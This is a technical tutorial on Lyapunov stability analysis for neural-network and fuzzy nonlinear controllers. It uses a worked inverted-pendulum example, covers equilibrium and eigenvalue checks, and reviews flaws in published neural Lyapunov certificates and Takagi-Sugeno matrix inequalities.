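# Lyapunov stability analysis of neural and fuzzy nonlinear control systems

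## Stability, Lyapunov functions and the two kinds of controller

Lyapunov stability analysis is a method for proving that a system settles at its intended equilibrium without solving its equations of motion. The proof uses a function, V, that behaves like the energy of a machine with friction. V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion of the system. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in 1892, and many engineers adopted it during the Cold War, when they faced strong nonlinearities in aerospace guidance systems that other methods could not handle. Neural networks and fuzzy rules now also serve as controllers, and sometimes as models of the machines being controlled. Both are generally nonlinear, so the standard tests for linear systems determine their behaviour only near the equilibrium.

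### The system and its place of rest

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a pendulum two numbers suffice, the angle and the angular speed. The pendulum that serves as the example throughout carries a mass of 1 kg on a rod 1 m long, and a motor at the pivot has to balance it upright. Let θ be the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular speed and u the motor's torque. With friction of 0.1 and gravity of 9.81 m/s², the motion obeys

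θ' = ω,  ω' = 9.81 sin θ − 0.1ω + u,

where a prime marks the rate of change in time (so θ'' is the same thing as ω'). The gravity term has a plus sign because it pushes a tilted pendulum further over. With the motor off, a small tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds.

A controller turns the state, or whatever the sensors measure of it, into the input u. The simple one here is linear, u = −12θ − 3ω, which pushes back against both tilt and speed. Substituting it into the equations removes u:

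θ' = ω,  ω' = 9.81 sin θ − 12θ − 3.1ω.

The *closed loop* is the system together with its controller, seen as one system without outside input. In continuous time, a system x' = f(x, u) with a controller u = π(x) gives the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)), or x' = g(x) for short. In discrete time, which suits a computer that acts at fixed intervals, the closed loop x(k+1) = g(x(k)) maps each state to the next one.

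An *equilibrium* is a state where the closed loop remains if it starts there. In continuous time this means g(x) = 0, and in discrete time g(x) = x. The controlled pendulum has only one equilibrium, upright and at rest, because 12θ is larger than 9.81 sin θ at every positive angle and smaller at every negative one. The formulas below follow the usual textbook convention of shifting the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at zero.

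### What stability means

An equilibrium is *stable* if a small enough push away from it never has more than small consequences. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, the system comes back. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which it comes back. Al Hokayem and Gallestey (2015), in *Lyapunov Stability Theory*, write the definitions in the usual way, with ‖x‖ for the distance of the state from the equilibrium:

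- The equilibrium is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε at all later times.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and δ can be small enough that x(t) also tends to 0.

Here ε is the tolerance somebody demands, however tight, and δ is how carefully one must then start.

Convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee stability, so the ε–δ condition is still needed. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in polar coordinates, with radius r and angle φ: r' = r(1 − r) and φ' = sin²(φ/2). Every motion except the one that stays at the origin converges to the point r = 1, φ = 0. But a motion that starts on the circle r = 1 with φ slightly above zero moves away from that point and travels the whole way round before approaching it again. Such motions start within any distance δ of the point,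 however small, so the point is unstable.

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) illustrates the region of attraction with a simple example, x' = −x + x³. When |x| < 1, the term −x dominates and the state converges to zero. When |x| > 1, the cubic term dominates and the state diverges. The region of attraction of x = 0 is therefore exactly the interval between −1 and 1. Stating only that x = 0 is asymptotically stable leaves out the size of this region, which usually determines whether a controller is useful.

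If the same equation is simulated from x = 1.000001, the state moves by less than a thousandth in the first three seconds and appears to be at rest, but it goes to infinity before the seventh second. A simulation follows one starting state for a finite time, whereas stability concerns every starting state in a region and all future time. Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, gives the infinite time span as the main reason why stability problems are hard and numerical methods cannot settle them. *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models* (2015) traces the crash of a YF-22 fighter prototype in April 1992 to the difficulty of analysing control systems with saturation, in which actuators hit their limits. It quotes the lesson that "stability in simulations does not imply stability of the physical control system". A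 stability proof covers every starting state in the region and all future time, but it applies to the equations and not to the aircraft itself.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange stated that a mechanical system without friction is stable where its potential energy has a minimum, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved it with a short argument from the conservation of total energy. In his doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*, Lyapunov saw that Dirichlet's argument works for any system of differential equations if one can find a function that behaves like energy. Hatvani explains that the great advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing the solutions, which for most nonlinear systems have no formula. The difficulty is finding the function, which has no general recipe and which the mathematician Yevgenii Barbashin, cited by Hatvani, called a mixture of fortune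 and art.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Take a continuous-time closed loop x' = g(x) with its equilibrium at 0, and suppose g is smooth enough that each start has exactly one motion. Let V be a function of the state with continuous slopes on some region D around 0. By the chain rule, V changes along a motion at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · g(x),

where ∇V is the list of slopes of V in each coordinate. The right-hand side contains the current state and the equations and nothing else, so one can compute it at any state without following a motion. The theorem then reads as follows. If V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state in D, and dV/dt ≤ 0 throughout D, then the equilibrium is stable. If dV/dt < 0 everywhere in D except at 0, it is asymptotically stable. The inequality on dV/dt is the *decrease condition*, and a V that meets the strict version is a *Lyapunov function*. A V that merely never increases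 is a *weak* Lyapunov function, and it takes LaSalle's invariance principle to get convergence out of it.

The proof of stability is geometric. Let ε be small enough that the ball of radius ε around the equilibrium lies inside D. On the surface of this ball, V has a positive minimum α. Let β be a number between 0 and α. The states in the ball with V ≤ β form a region that does not touch the surface, and because V never increases along a motion, a motion that starts in this region cannot reach the surface. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, some smaller ball of radius δ around the equilibrium fits inside the region. Every motion that starts within δ of the equilibrium therefore stays within ε of it.

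Dahleh and colleagues argue by contradiction that the state converges to the equilibrium. V decreases and cannot drop below zero, so it approaches some limit c. Suppose c were positive. Then the state would always stay at least some fixed distance from the equilibrium, and on the shell between that distance and ε, dV/dt would have a largest value −γ, with γ positive. V would fall by at least γ every second and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So c is 0, and the state tends to the equilibrium, the only point where V is 0.

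Two stronger versions of the Lyapunov conditions recur in the literature. If dV/dt ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, then V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−κt), which gives a minimum rate of convergence. If D is the whole space and V grows without limit as the state goes to infinity, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. Tedrake points out that without the growth requirement, V could decrease forever while the state escapes to infinity.

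In discrete time there is no derivative, and the difference between successive values takes its place. The decrease condition becomes

V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in D other than 0,

that is, V at the next state is smaller than V at the present one. The motion now jumps, so a version confined to a region D also has to make sure that the next state stays in D. V need only be continuous. For x(k+1) = −0.5x(k), for instance, V = |x| halves at every step, and its corner at zero does no harm. The difference matters once V is a neural network, because networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, are full of such kinks.

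### Why sublevel sets matter

The theorem so far shows only that *some* ball around the equilibrium is safe. We can get a region of definite size from a *sublevel set*, the set of all states at which V is at most a given number c. Suppose this set is bounded and dV/dt is negative everywhere on it except at the equilibrium. To leave the set, a motion would have to cross the boundary, where V = c, and V would have to rise above c. But V is falling on the boundary, so every motion that starts in the set stays in it, and the set is called *forward invariant*. The argument about the limit of V then applies to every motion in the set, so they all tend to the equilibrium and the whole set lies in the region of attraction.

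In Tedrake's one-dimensional example, V = x²/2 has the derivative −x² + x⁴, which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero. Each sublevel set with c below 1/2 therefore lies in the region of attraction, and together these sets fill the interval from −1 to 1, which is the whole region. Usually the sublevel sets of a given V fill only part of the region of attraction, and a different V would give a different part.

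In discrete time the state jumps instead of moving continuously, so a stability proof must also rule out jumps that leave the region where the conditions were checked. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving properties of neural control loops by computer, describes software that checks conditions on a box B of states around the equilibrium. Let S be the part of the box where V(x) < ρ. For every x in S, the next state g(x) must lie in B and satisfy V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ between 0 and 1. The inequality gives V(g(x)) < ρ, and since g(x) is in B, it is also in S. Without the requirement that g(x) lie in B, a step could land outside the box at a point where V is small but the conditions were never checked, and the proof would not cover the steps after it.

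### The pendulum, by hand

For small angles sin θ is close to θ. Replacing one by the other turns the pendulum's closed loop into a linear system,

θ' = ω,  ω' = −2.19θ − 3.1ω,

whose eigenvalues are about −1.09 and −2.01. These are its rates of growth, and since both are negative the linear system decays to zero. A theorem in Al Hokayem and Gallestey's notes, which goes back to Lyapunov, carries this over to the true pendulum near upright. How near, the eigenvalues do not reveal.

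For that one needs a function, and this one works:

V = 5.29θ² + 2θω + ω².

It equals (θ + ω)² + 4.29θ², so it is positive except at θ = ω = 0. Along the linear system,

dV/dt = 10.58θω + 2ω² + (2θ + 2ω)(−2.19θ − 3.1ω) = −4.38θ² − 4.2ω².

The terms in θω add up to 10.58 − 6.2 − 4.38 = 0, because 5.29 was chosen as 2.19 + 3.1 to make them cancel. The derivative is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, and V at least halves every 0.92 seconds. For linear systems, such functions can be found systematically. If the system is x' = Ax and V = xᵀPx with P symmetric, the method is to choose any positive definite matrix Q (one with xᵀQx > 0 for every nonzero x) and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. If the system is stable, there is exactly one solution P, and it is positive definite. The V above uses the P obtained when Q is the diagonal matrix with entries 4.38 and 4.2.

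The real pendulum has sin θ in it, and that adds a term:

dV/dt = −4.38θ² − 4.2ω² − 19.62(θ + ω)(θ − sin θ).

For angles up to 1 radian, θ − sin θ has the same sign as θ and at most a sixth of its size. The piece with θ(θ − sin θ) therefore only helps. The piece with ω(θ − sin θ) can hurt, but by no more than 3.27|θω|, which is at most 1.64(θ² + ω²). What remains is

dV/dt ≤ −2.74θ² − 2.56ω²,

still negative. Because V ≥ 4.29θ², every state with V ≤ 4.29 has an angle of at most 1 radian, so this sublevel set lies in the region of attraction of the true pendulum. It is an ellipse that reaches out to tilts of 57 degrees and speeds of 2.3 radians per second, though not both at once.

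The strip |θ| ≤ 1, where V decreases, cannot replace the ellipse because trajectories can leave it. From θ = 0.9, ω = 2, for example, the pendulum swings past 1 radian within about 0.06 seconds. It does recover from there, and a tighter estimate of θ − sin θ would enlarge the ellipse. This analysis assumes that the motor can deliver whatever torque the formula requires.

### Neural controllers and fuzzy controllers

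A *neural controller* is a neural network that maps the state or the measurements to the control input. A network with one hidden layer computes u = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂: it forms weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds up the results with further weights. The numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ come from training, which adjusts them until the controller does well on examples or in simulation. A single hidden unit is enough to see the effect on the pendulum. Take σ to be tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and let

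u = −20 tanh(0.6θ + 0.15ω).

Near upright, tanh(z) is close to z, so this controller is almost the same as −12θ − 3ω, and the same V proves stability there. Far from upright, the torque levels off at 20 newton-metres and the linear calculation no longer applies. Practical networks have many units, each bending in a different place, and their formulas are too complicated to understand at a glance.

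A *fuzzy controller* starts from rules a person can read. In Babuška's textbook *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* (2010) it is any controller with a nonlinear mapping that somebody has defined by fuzzy if–then rules. "Fuzzy" refers to the boundaries of the terms in the rules. A *membership function* assigns to each state a weight between 0 and 1 for each term, so that a temperature of 20 °C, in one of Babuška's examples, is "high" to degree 0.4 and "medium" to degree 0.2 at the same time. For the pendulum, two rules might read:

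- If the pendulum is near upright, then u = −12θ − 3ω.
- If the pendulum is far from upright, then u = −10θ − 3ω.

The smaller gain at large angles makes sense because gravity's torque grows more slowly than the angle. Suppose the weight of "near" is 1 − |θ| for angles up to 1 radian and 0 beyond, and "far" has the remaining weight. The controller averages the two outputs using these weights. At θ = 0.25 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the blended gain on the angle is 11.5 and u = −2.875 − 3ω. For angles up to 1 radian, the two rules together give u = −(12 − 2|θ|)θ − 3ω, which is nonlinear although each rule is linear.

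Rules of this kind, with a formula in the "then" part, are named after Takagi and Sugeno, who introduced them in 1985. The other common type, the Mamdani controller, uses words in both parts, as in "if the error is small and negative and its rate of change is zero, then the control is small and negative". Babuška builds one with five terms for the error and five for its rate of change, which gives 25 rules. A last step, defuzzification, turns the resulting fuzzy set into one number for the actuator. Rules let a designer change the controller's behaviour locally. Babuška's example is a motor with static friction, where a proportional controller leaves a lasting error because a small torque does not move the motor. He corrects this with three rules that copy the linear controller exactly and two more that forbid a small torque when the error is small.

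Lyapunov's theorem uses only a controller's map from state to input, whether that map is written as fuzzy rules or as a neural network. Babuška similarly remarks that the process responds to the nonlinearity itself, however the designer wrote it down. The form still affects which structure a proof can exploit, since a fuzzy rule base is a weighted mixture of a few linear pieces and a neural network is layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

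### Where a learned part can sit

The decrease condition contains three functions, any of which may be learned. These are the controller π, the system model f, and the Lyapunov function V. In discrete time, Li and colleagues write the condition as a single expression, V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))). When all three functions are networks, a computer can evaluate and bound this expression as one large network.

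A learned controller, a learned V and a learned model carry different risks. If the controller is a network, the proof can use the exact weights that the machine will run, so the only discrepancy is the computer's rounding error. If V is a network, any function it learns will do as long as it meets the conditions at every state in the region. *Learning* V is therefore a way around the lack of a recipe for constructing it, and *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveyed a field that was already training networks to find such functions together with the controllers they certify. (A *certificate* is a function with a checked proof that it guarantees some property of the closed loop.) A learned model needs the most care, because the proof holds for the machine only as far as the model matches it. This is true whether the model is a network fitted to measurements or a Takagi-Sugeno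 blend of linear systems.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on a quadrotor that moves in a plane. The controller and the Lyapunov function V are trained networks, and a third, shallow network approximates the flight dynamics, so ReLU units are the only nonlinearity in the problem. The software has to verify the Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A successful verification applies to the network model of the dynamics, and extending it to the original flight equations would require a bound on that model's error at every state in the ring.

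## Writing down the closed loop and checking its equilibrium

A stability proof applies to one set of equations and one set of states. Before looking for a Lyapunov function V, an analyst therefore writes down the closed loop with everything that affects its motion, then chooses which states to consider and what to claim about them. Two quick tests at the target state can then show that a search for V would fail.

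### Actuator limits

The hand calculation for the pendulum assumed a motor of unlimited strength. With a largest torque u_max, the second equation becomes

ω' = 9.81 sin θ − 0.1ω + sat(−12θ − 3ω),

where sat leaves its argument alone between −u_max and u_max and otherwise returns the nearer limit. Inside the ellipse V ≤ 4.29, the expression −12θ − 3ω reaches at most 10.94 newton-metres. (The largest value of a linear function aᵀx on the set xᵀPx ≤ c is the square root of c·aᵀP⁻¹a.) A motor that can deliver this much never saturates in the ellipse, and the proof stands unchanged.

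A weaker motor shrinks the region this calculation covers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, test a pendulum under two torque limits, 8.15 and 1.02 times mgl, where mgl is the largest torque that gravity can exert on it. For the pendulum used here these limits are 80 and 10 newton-metres. At 10 the controller saturates near the edge of the ellipse, and the calculation covers only V ≤ 3.59, which reaches tilts of 52 degrees instead of 57. Motions that saturate the controller may well converge too, but showing this takes another argument. Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, likewise accept only sublevel sets on which the linear controller they use for comparison stays within the limit. With one training method, Li and colleagues certified regions with an average area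 (angle times angular speed) of about 2,950 under the large limit and 1,170 under the small one.

### The region of interest and the clock

The *region of interest* is the set of states on which the analyst will check the conditions. The certified sublevel set has to fit inside it, so a small region limits how large that set can be, while a large region takes more computation to check. The model must also be valid throughout the region. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) study a vehicle that follows a circle of radius 10 m, and their equation divides by 10 − d, where d is the distance error. They train on errors up to 3 and then extend the verified region to errors of at most 9, because the equation is undefined at the centre of the circle, where d = 10.

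A model can either count an angle's full turns or restrict the angle to a single turn. The pendulum model of Ledesma Martin and Pauli counts turns, and the region extends 12 radians on either side of zero, almost two full turns. When the pendulum is upright and at rest at θ = 2π, the controller −12θ − 3ω would still apply about 75 newton-metres to turn it back to θ = 0. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) keeps the angle between −π and π and feeds its sine and cosine to the networks, so their inputs don't jump where −π meets π.

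The stability check can be done in continuous or discrete time. A continuous-time check multiplies the slopes of V by the dynamics, and Li and colleagues attribute their trouble with six-dimensional systems to these products, which are hard to bound tightly. A discrete-time check needs only V at two successive states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli discretize with the forward Euler rule, which treats the rate of change as constant for 0.05 seconds, so the next state is x + 0.05 f(x, u). This rule keeps the equilibria exactly, because x + 0.05 f = x only where f = 0. Everywhere else it is an approximation, and the effects of sampling on the real machine need a separate analysis.

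### What to claim

A *local* claim guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of unstated size, a *regional* claim specifies the set of starting states, and a *global* claim covers every state. *Ultimate boundedness* is weaker in another way, because the state ends up within a known distance of the target but may not converge to it.

A controller that depends continuously on the sine and cosine of a pendulum's angle cannot stabilise the upright position from every starting state. At zero speed the net torque is 9.81 sin θ + u. To stabilise the upright position, this torque must push the pendulum back from both sides, so it is negative just above θ = 0 and positive just below θ = 2π, which is the same position. The torque must therefore be zero at some angle in between, where the pendulum can also rest.

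Computer checks often prove only boundedness, even when the paper's title implies stability. Near the equilibrium, V and its rate of decrease both shrink to zero, and numerical error can keep the solver from determining their signs. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, therefore left a small ball around the target out of the check, on the grounds that deviations this small are physically insignificant. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) also leaves out a neighborhood of the equilibrium, which for the pendulum takes up less than 0.007% of the region. Such a proof shows only that motions reach the excluded neighborhood, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli state that it does not establish asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues make the weaker claim precise. If V falls wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and no motion can leave through the edge of the region, then every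 motion that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set where V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

### The equilibrium test

Let x* be the target state and u* an input that holds the system there, so that f(x*, u*) = 0, or f(x*, u*) = x* in discrete time. The target state is an equilibrium of the closed loop if the controller outputs u* at x*.

For the upright pendulum, u* is zero, and all the controllers in the first section pass the equilibrium check. In other systems, u* is not zero. A 0.486 kg quadrotor needs about 1.19 newtons from each of its four rotors to hover. A vehicle with a 1 m wheelbase needs a steering angle of arctan(1/10), or about 5.7 degrees, to follow a circle of 10 m radius.

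A controller that fails the equilibrium test moves the state away from x*. Any Lyapunov candidate V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, so V must rise during this motion, and dV/dt is positive at states arbitrarily close to x*.

### Published certificates that failed the test

Li and colleagues found this fault in two earlier methods. One is that of Chang and colleagues, whose code used a controller without a constant term, so that its output at the target was always zero. This is right for the pendulum and wrong for path following. The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* prints the equation for the heading error θₑ on a circle of radius 1,

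θₑ' = v tan(u)/L − v cos θₑ/(1 − d),

together with the controller u = −0.8471d − 1.6414θₑ. At the target, with d = θₑ = 0, the first term vanishes and the second equals −v. The vehicle drives straight ahead while the path curves away. For a wheelbase L of 1 the loop does have a rest state, but at d ≈ −0.64, where the distance error has finally turned the wheels far enough. This lies inside the region ‖x‖ ≤ 0.8 for which the appendix reports a valid Lyapunov function, although dV/dt is zero at any rest state, whatever V is. A solver that received these equations should have flagged that state, so the equations in the code may have differed from the printed ones.

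The theory behind the other method, by Wang and Fazlyab, assumes that the origin is an equilibrium, but their controller does not enforce this. None of the released networks that Li and colleagues tested gave the correct output at the origin. The value of u(0) is 0.3733 on the double integrator and −0.0633 on the Van der Pol system, and it should be zero on both.

The double integrator, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = u, describes a unit mass on a frictionless track, with position x₁ and speed x₂. The force u is limited to 1. At the origin, where the mass should stay at rest, the network applies a force of 0.3733, more than a third of the maximum. If this force hardly changes in the first half second, a mass starting at rest there moves 0.047 and reaches a speed of 0.19. The mass can stay at rest only where the network's output is zero, so the origin is not an equilibrium.

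How far away the mass settles depends on how the controller's output changes with the state. Suppose the controller were u = 0.3733 − x₁ − 1.73x₂. Its gains are those of the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs, with all weights equal. With z = x₁ − 0.3733, the motion obeys z'' = −z − 1.73z', which is stable but around the wrong point. The mass is at 0.10 after one second and 0.36 after four, and it settles at 0.3733.

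The solver did not detect this because Wang and Fazlyab also left out a small ball around the origin. Their check requires strict decrease outside the ball, which rules out rest states there. If the solver's answer is correct, the true rest state lies inside the ball, and the network's output has to drop from 0.3733 to zero within that distance. For a ball of radius 0.1, this means an average slope of at least 3.7. The certificate would then still show that motions end up near the origin, but the claim that they converge to the origin is false.

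The Van der Pol error has a milder effect. In the form Li and colleagues use, x₁'' = −x₁ + (1 − x₁²)x₁' + u, the −x₁ term acts as a spring, so a constant input of −0.0633 shifts the equilibrium by only 0.0633.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, reran two methods that do not check the Lyapunov conditions inside a small ball around the target. The ball's radius was 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for path following. In the better cases, the minimum of V was slightly off the target. In others, the conditions failed around the target, but only inside the ball. A few candidates passed the solver's check but were not Lyapunov functions at all.

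### The repair

Li and colleagues build the equilibrium into the output formula. If N is the raw network and c the input limit, their controller is

u(x) = c · tanh( N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c) ).

At x = x* the two network terms cancel and tanh undoes tanh⁻¹, so the output is exactly u* for any weights. The subtraction goes inside the tanh so that the output also stays between −c and c. Subtracting 0.3733 from the final output of the double-integrator network would correct the value at the origin, but it would shift the range to −1.37 to 0.63, which exceeds the limit on one side and leaves some of the actuator's range unused on the other. Inside the tanh, the correction is tanh⁻¹(0.3733) = 0.392, and the range does not change. The formula requires u* to lie strictly between −c and c, so the actuator must have some capacity left in both directions at the equilibrium.

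Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, had already computed the input as N(x) − N(x*) + u*, clipped to its limits. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), whose example is an iron ball held at a set height, adds to u* a network term that depends on x − x* and is zero at x*. Making any of these changes after training alters the input at nearly every state, so V must be checked again. It is better to train with the formula in place.

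It is easy to assume the equilibrium condition and forget to check it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's convergence result, from November 2026, explicitly assumes it, and the linear controller that their network first imitates has the right offset for the circle. The network has ReLU activations and unconstrained constant terms, and imitation brings its output at the target close to the right value but does not make it exact. Evaluating the network with its final weights at x* checks the condition and takes one line of code.

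### The eigenvalues of the linearised loop

If the target passes, the next test approximates the closed loop near it by the linear system x' = Ax, where A contains the partial derivatives of g at the target. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, the target is asymptotically stable. If any has a positive real part, the target is unstable and no V exists. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, x' = x³ and x' = −x³ both have A = 0, but the first diverges and the second converges. The same rules hold in discrete time, except that the eigenvalues' magnitudes are compared to 1 instead of their real parts to 0.

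For a network, the software that trains it also computes these slopes. Near the target, a ReLU network is usually an exact linear formula plus a constant, as *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) explains. It stabilises the target if the constant is zero and the gains match those of a stabilising linear controller. A trained network generally does not meet these conditions exactly. If the target lies on a kink, no single A exists and the test does not apply without modification.

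Stable eigenvalues at the target don't establish how far from it the pendulum can start and still recover. The controller −5 tanh(2.4θ + 0.6ω) has the same slopes at the target as −12θ − 3ω, so both give the same stable eigenvalues, −1.09 and −2.01 (0.946 and 0.899 when discretized with a forward Euler step of 0.05 seconds). But the tanh controller never applies more than 5 newton-metres. Beyond about 21 degrees from upright, the torque from gravity exceeds this limit, and a pendulum released from rest at 22 degrees falls over.

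Stable eigenvalues can still cover a small ball around the target that a computer check leaves out. They guarantee a quadratic Lyapunov function V near the target, and for the linear controller with a strong enough motor, the ellipse V ≤ 4.29 contains a ball of radius 0.88. Suppose a learned Lyapunov function passes the check everywhere in its sublevel set except in a ball of radius 0.2 around the target. Every motion in the set reaches that ball, which lies inside the ellipse, and so converges to the target. Together the two functions prove asymptotic stability, which the learned one alone does not.

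### Matching the method to the component

The remaining step is to find V, and the method depends on which part of the loop is fuzzy or learned. Each method uses the equilibrium differently. For a fixed network, for example, *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) passes the target through the layers to get the value at every neuron, then bounds each neuron's function around that value.

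| Component | Method | Usual claim | What to check at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules with linear formulas | One quadratic V for all rules, from linear matrix inequalities | Global for the blended model, regional if the model holds only in a region | The weighted rule outputs, including any constant terms, equal u* |
| Weights that adapt during operation | A V that also contains the errors in the weights | Convergence if the approximator can be exact, otherwise ultimate boundedness | The output changes with the weights, so a single evaluation is not enough |
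| Network with fixed weights | Two straight lines that enclose each neuron's function, then a quadratic V | Local or regional | The target's value at every neuron, since the bounds are built around it |
| Learned V | Training on counterexamples, then a check of every state in the region | Regional, or boundedness if the check leaves out a ball | The final weights give u*, preferably through the output formula |

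## Fuzzy controllers: one quadratic function for all the rules

A fuzzy controller whose rules contain linear formulas is a weighted blend of linear controllers. Engineers can often write the controlled system as a blend of linear systems, which makes the closed loop one too. If one quadratic function V = xᵀPx decreases for every linear system in the closed-loop blend, it decreases for the blend itself. Finding the matrix P is a convex problem, so a computer can either find one or show that none exists. But many stable systems have no such P. Rules whose parameters adapt during operation need a different V.

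### The pendulum as two linear systems

A *Takagi-Sugeno model* has the form

x' = Σᵢ hᵢ(x)(Aᵢx + Bᵢu),

with one pair of matrices Aᵢ, Bᵢ per rule. The membership weights hᵢ add up to 1 at every state. Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, fitted such rules to measured inputs and outputs, and their two industrial applications were a water cleaning process and a converter in steel-making. If the equations of motion are already known, the rules can come from the equations, and Tanaka and Wang (2001), in *Fuzzy Control Systems Design and Analysis*, describe how.

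The pendulum's only nonlinear term is 9.81 sin θ, which equals 9.81 (sin θ/θ) θ. For tilts up to 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, sin θ/θ lies between 0.827 and 1. Gravity therefore acts like a linear term whose coefficient varies between 8.11 and 9.81, and these two extremes give the two rules:

- If the pendulum is near upright, then ω' = 9.81θ − 0.1ω + u.
- If the pendulum is near 60 degrees, then ω' = 8.11θ − 0.1ω + u.

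In matrix form A₁ = [[0, 1], [9.81, −0.1]] and A₂ = [[0, 1], [8.11, −0.1]], written row by row, and both rules have B = [0, 1]ᵀ. The weights follow from the requirement that the blend equal the original term:

h₁ = (sin θ/θ − 0.827)/0.173,  h₂ = 1 − h₁.

At θ = 0.5, for instance, h₁ is 0.76 and h₂ is 0.24, and the blended coefficient is 9.41, which is exactly 9.81 sin(0.5)/0.5. The model involves no approximation at any tilt up to 60 degrees, and it does not apply beyond. (The method for trained networks encloses each neuron between two lines in much the same way.)

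Each further nonlinear term doubles the number of rules. Tanaka and Wang's pendulum on a moving cart has four such terms, so its model needs 16 rules. They also build a two-rule model by linearising near upright and near 88 degrees and blending the results with triangular weights. This model is approximate, so a proof for it does not apply to the real pendulum without a bound on the error. In their simulations, the fuzzy controller based on the two-rule model recovered from initial tilts of up to 88 degrees, while the linear controller from the near-upright rule failed above 45 degrees.

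### One gain for each rule

The usual controller for such a model has one linear gain Fⱼ per rule and blends the gains with the model's own weights:

u = −Σⱼ hⱼ(x) Fⱼx.

This design is called *parallel distributed compensation*. Wang, Tanaka and Griffin (1996) used it in *An approach to fuzzy control of nonlinear systems* to stabilise a class of nonlinear systems. Tanaka and Wang trace it back to Kang and Sugeno, whose procedure did not address stability. For the pendulum, let F₁ = (12, 3), the gains used so far, and F₂ = (10.3, 3).

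Substituting the controller into the model gives

x' = Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢhⱼ Gᵢⱼ x,  where Gᵢⱼ = Aᵢ − BᵢFⱼ.

The double sum contains cross terms such as G₁₂, in which the gain designed for one rule acts on the linear system of another. These terms are unavoidable because several rules are active at once in most states.

The gains were no accident. Since 9.81 − 12 = −2.19 and 8.11 − 10.3 = −2.19, the two matched pairs G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the same matrix, [[0, 1], [−2.19, −3.1]]. Working out the blend shows that the fuzzy controller is very nearly

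u = −9.83 sin θ − 2.17θ − 3ω.

The controller cancels the nonlinearity in gravity's torque and leaves a linear system. Tanaka and Wang call this global linearization. It works only if the feedback can give every rule the same closed-loop matrix G, which is not always possible.

### Stable rules can make an unstable blend

It is tempting to check the eigenvalues of each rule separately. Tanaka and Wang show why this fails, with a discrete-time system whose two rules are

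A₁ = [[1, −0.5], [1, 0]] and A₂ = [[−1, −0.5], [1, 0]].

Each rule is stable by itself, with eigenvalues of magnitude 0.71, but in a simulation the blend diverges from the starting state (0.90, −0.70). The product A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1.87, so applying the two rules in turn can nearly double the state every two steps. Stability also depends on the weights. With equal weights everywhere, the system is the average of the two matrices, which is stable. In Tanaka and Wang's plots, the region of attraction grows as the transition between the rules becomes more gradual.

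A common P rules out this behaviour because, if V decreases at every step whichever rule applies, no sequence of rules can make the state grow. For x(k+1) = Σᵢ hᵢAᵢx(k), the condition Tanaka and Sugeno (1992) gave in *Stability analysis and design of fuzzy control systems* is that one positive definite P makes AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P negative definite for every rule. In continuous time, AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ must be negative definite instead.

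### The matrix inequalities

For the closed loop with its double sum, let Sᵢⱼ = GᵢⱼᵀP + PGᵢⱼ. The derivative of V = xᵀPx is then

dV/dt = Σᵢ hᵢ² xᵀSᵢᵢx + Σ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ hᵢhⱼ xᵀ(Sᵢⱼ + Sⱼᵢ)x.

The weights and their products are never negative, and at least one weight is positive. So dV/dt is negative at every nonzero state if

- P is positive definite,
- Sᵢᵢ is negative definite for every rule i, and
- Sᵢⱼ + Sⱼᵢ is negative definite for every pair i < j.

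Each condition is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), meaning that the unknown P enters linearly and the expression must be positive or negative definite. Pairs of rules that are never active together need no inequality.

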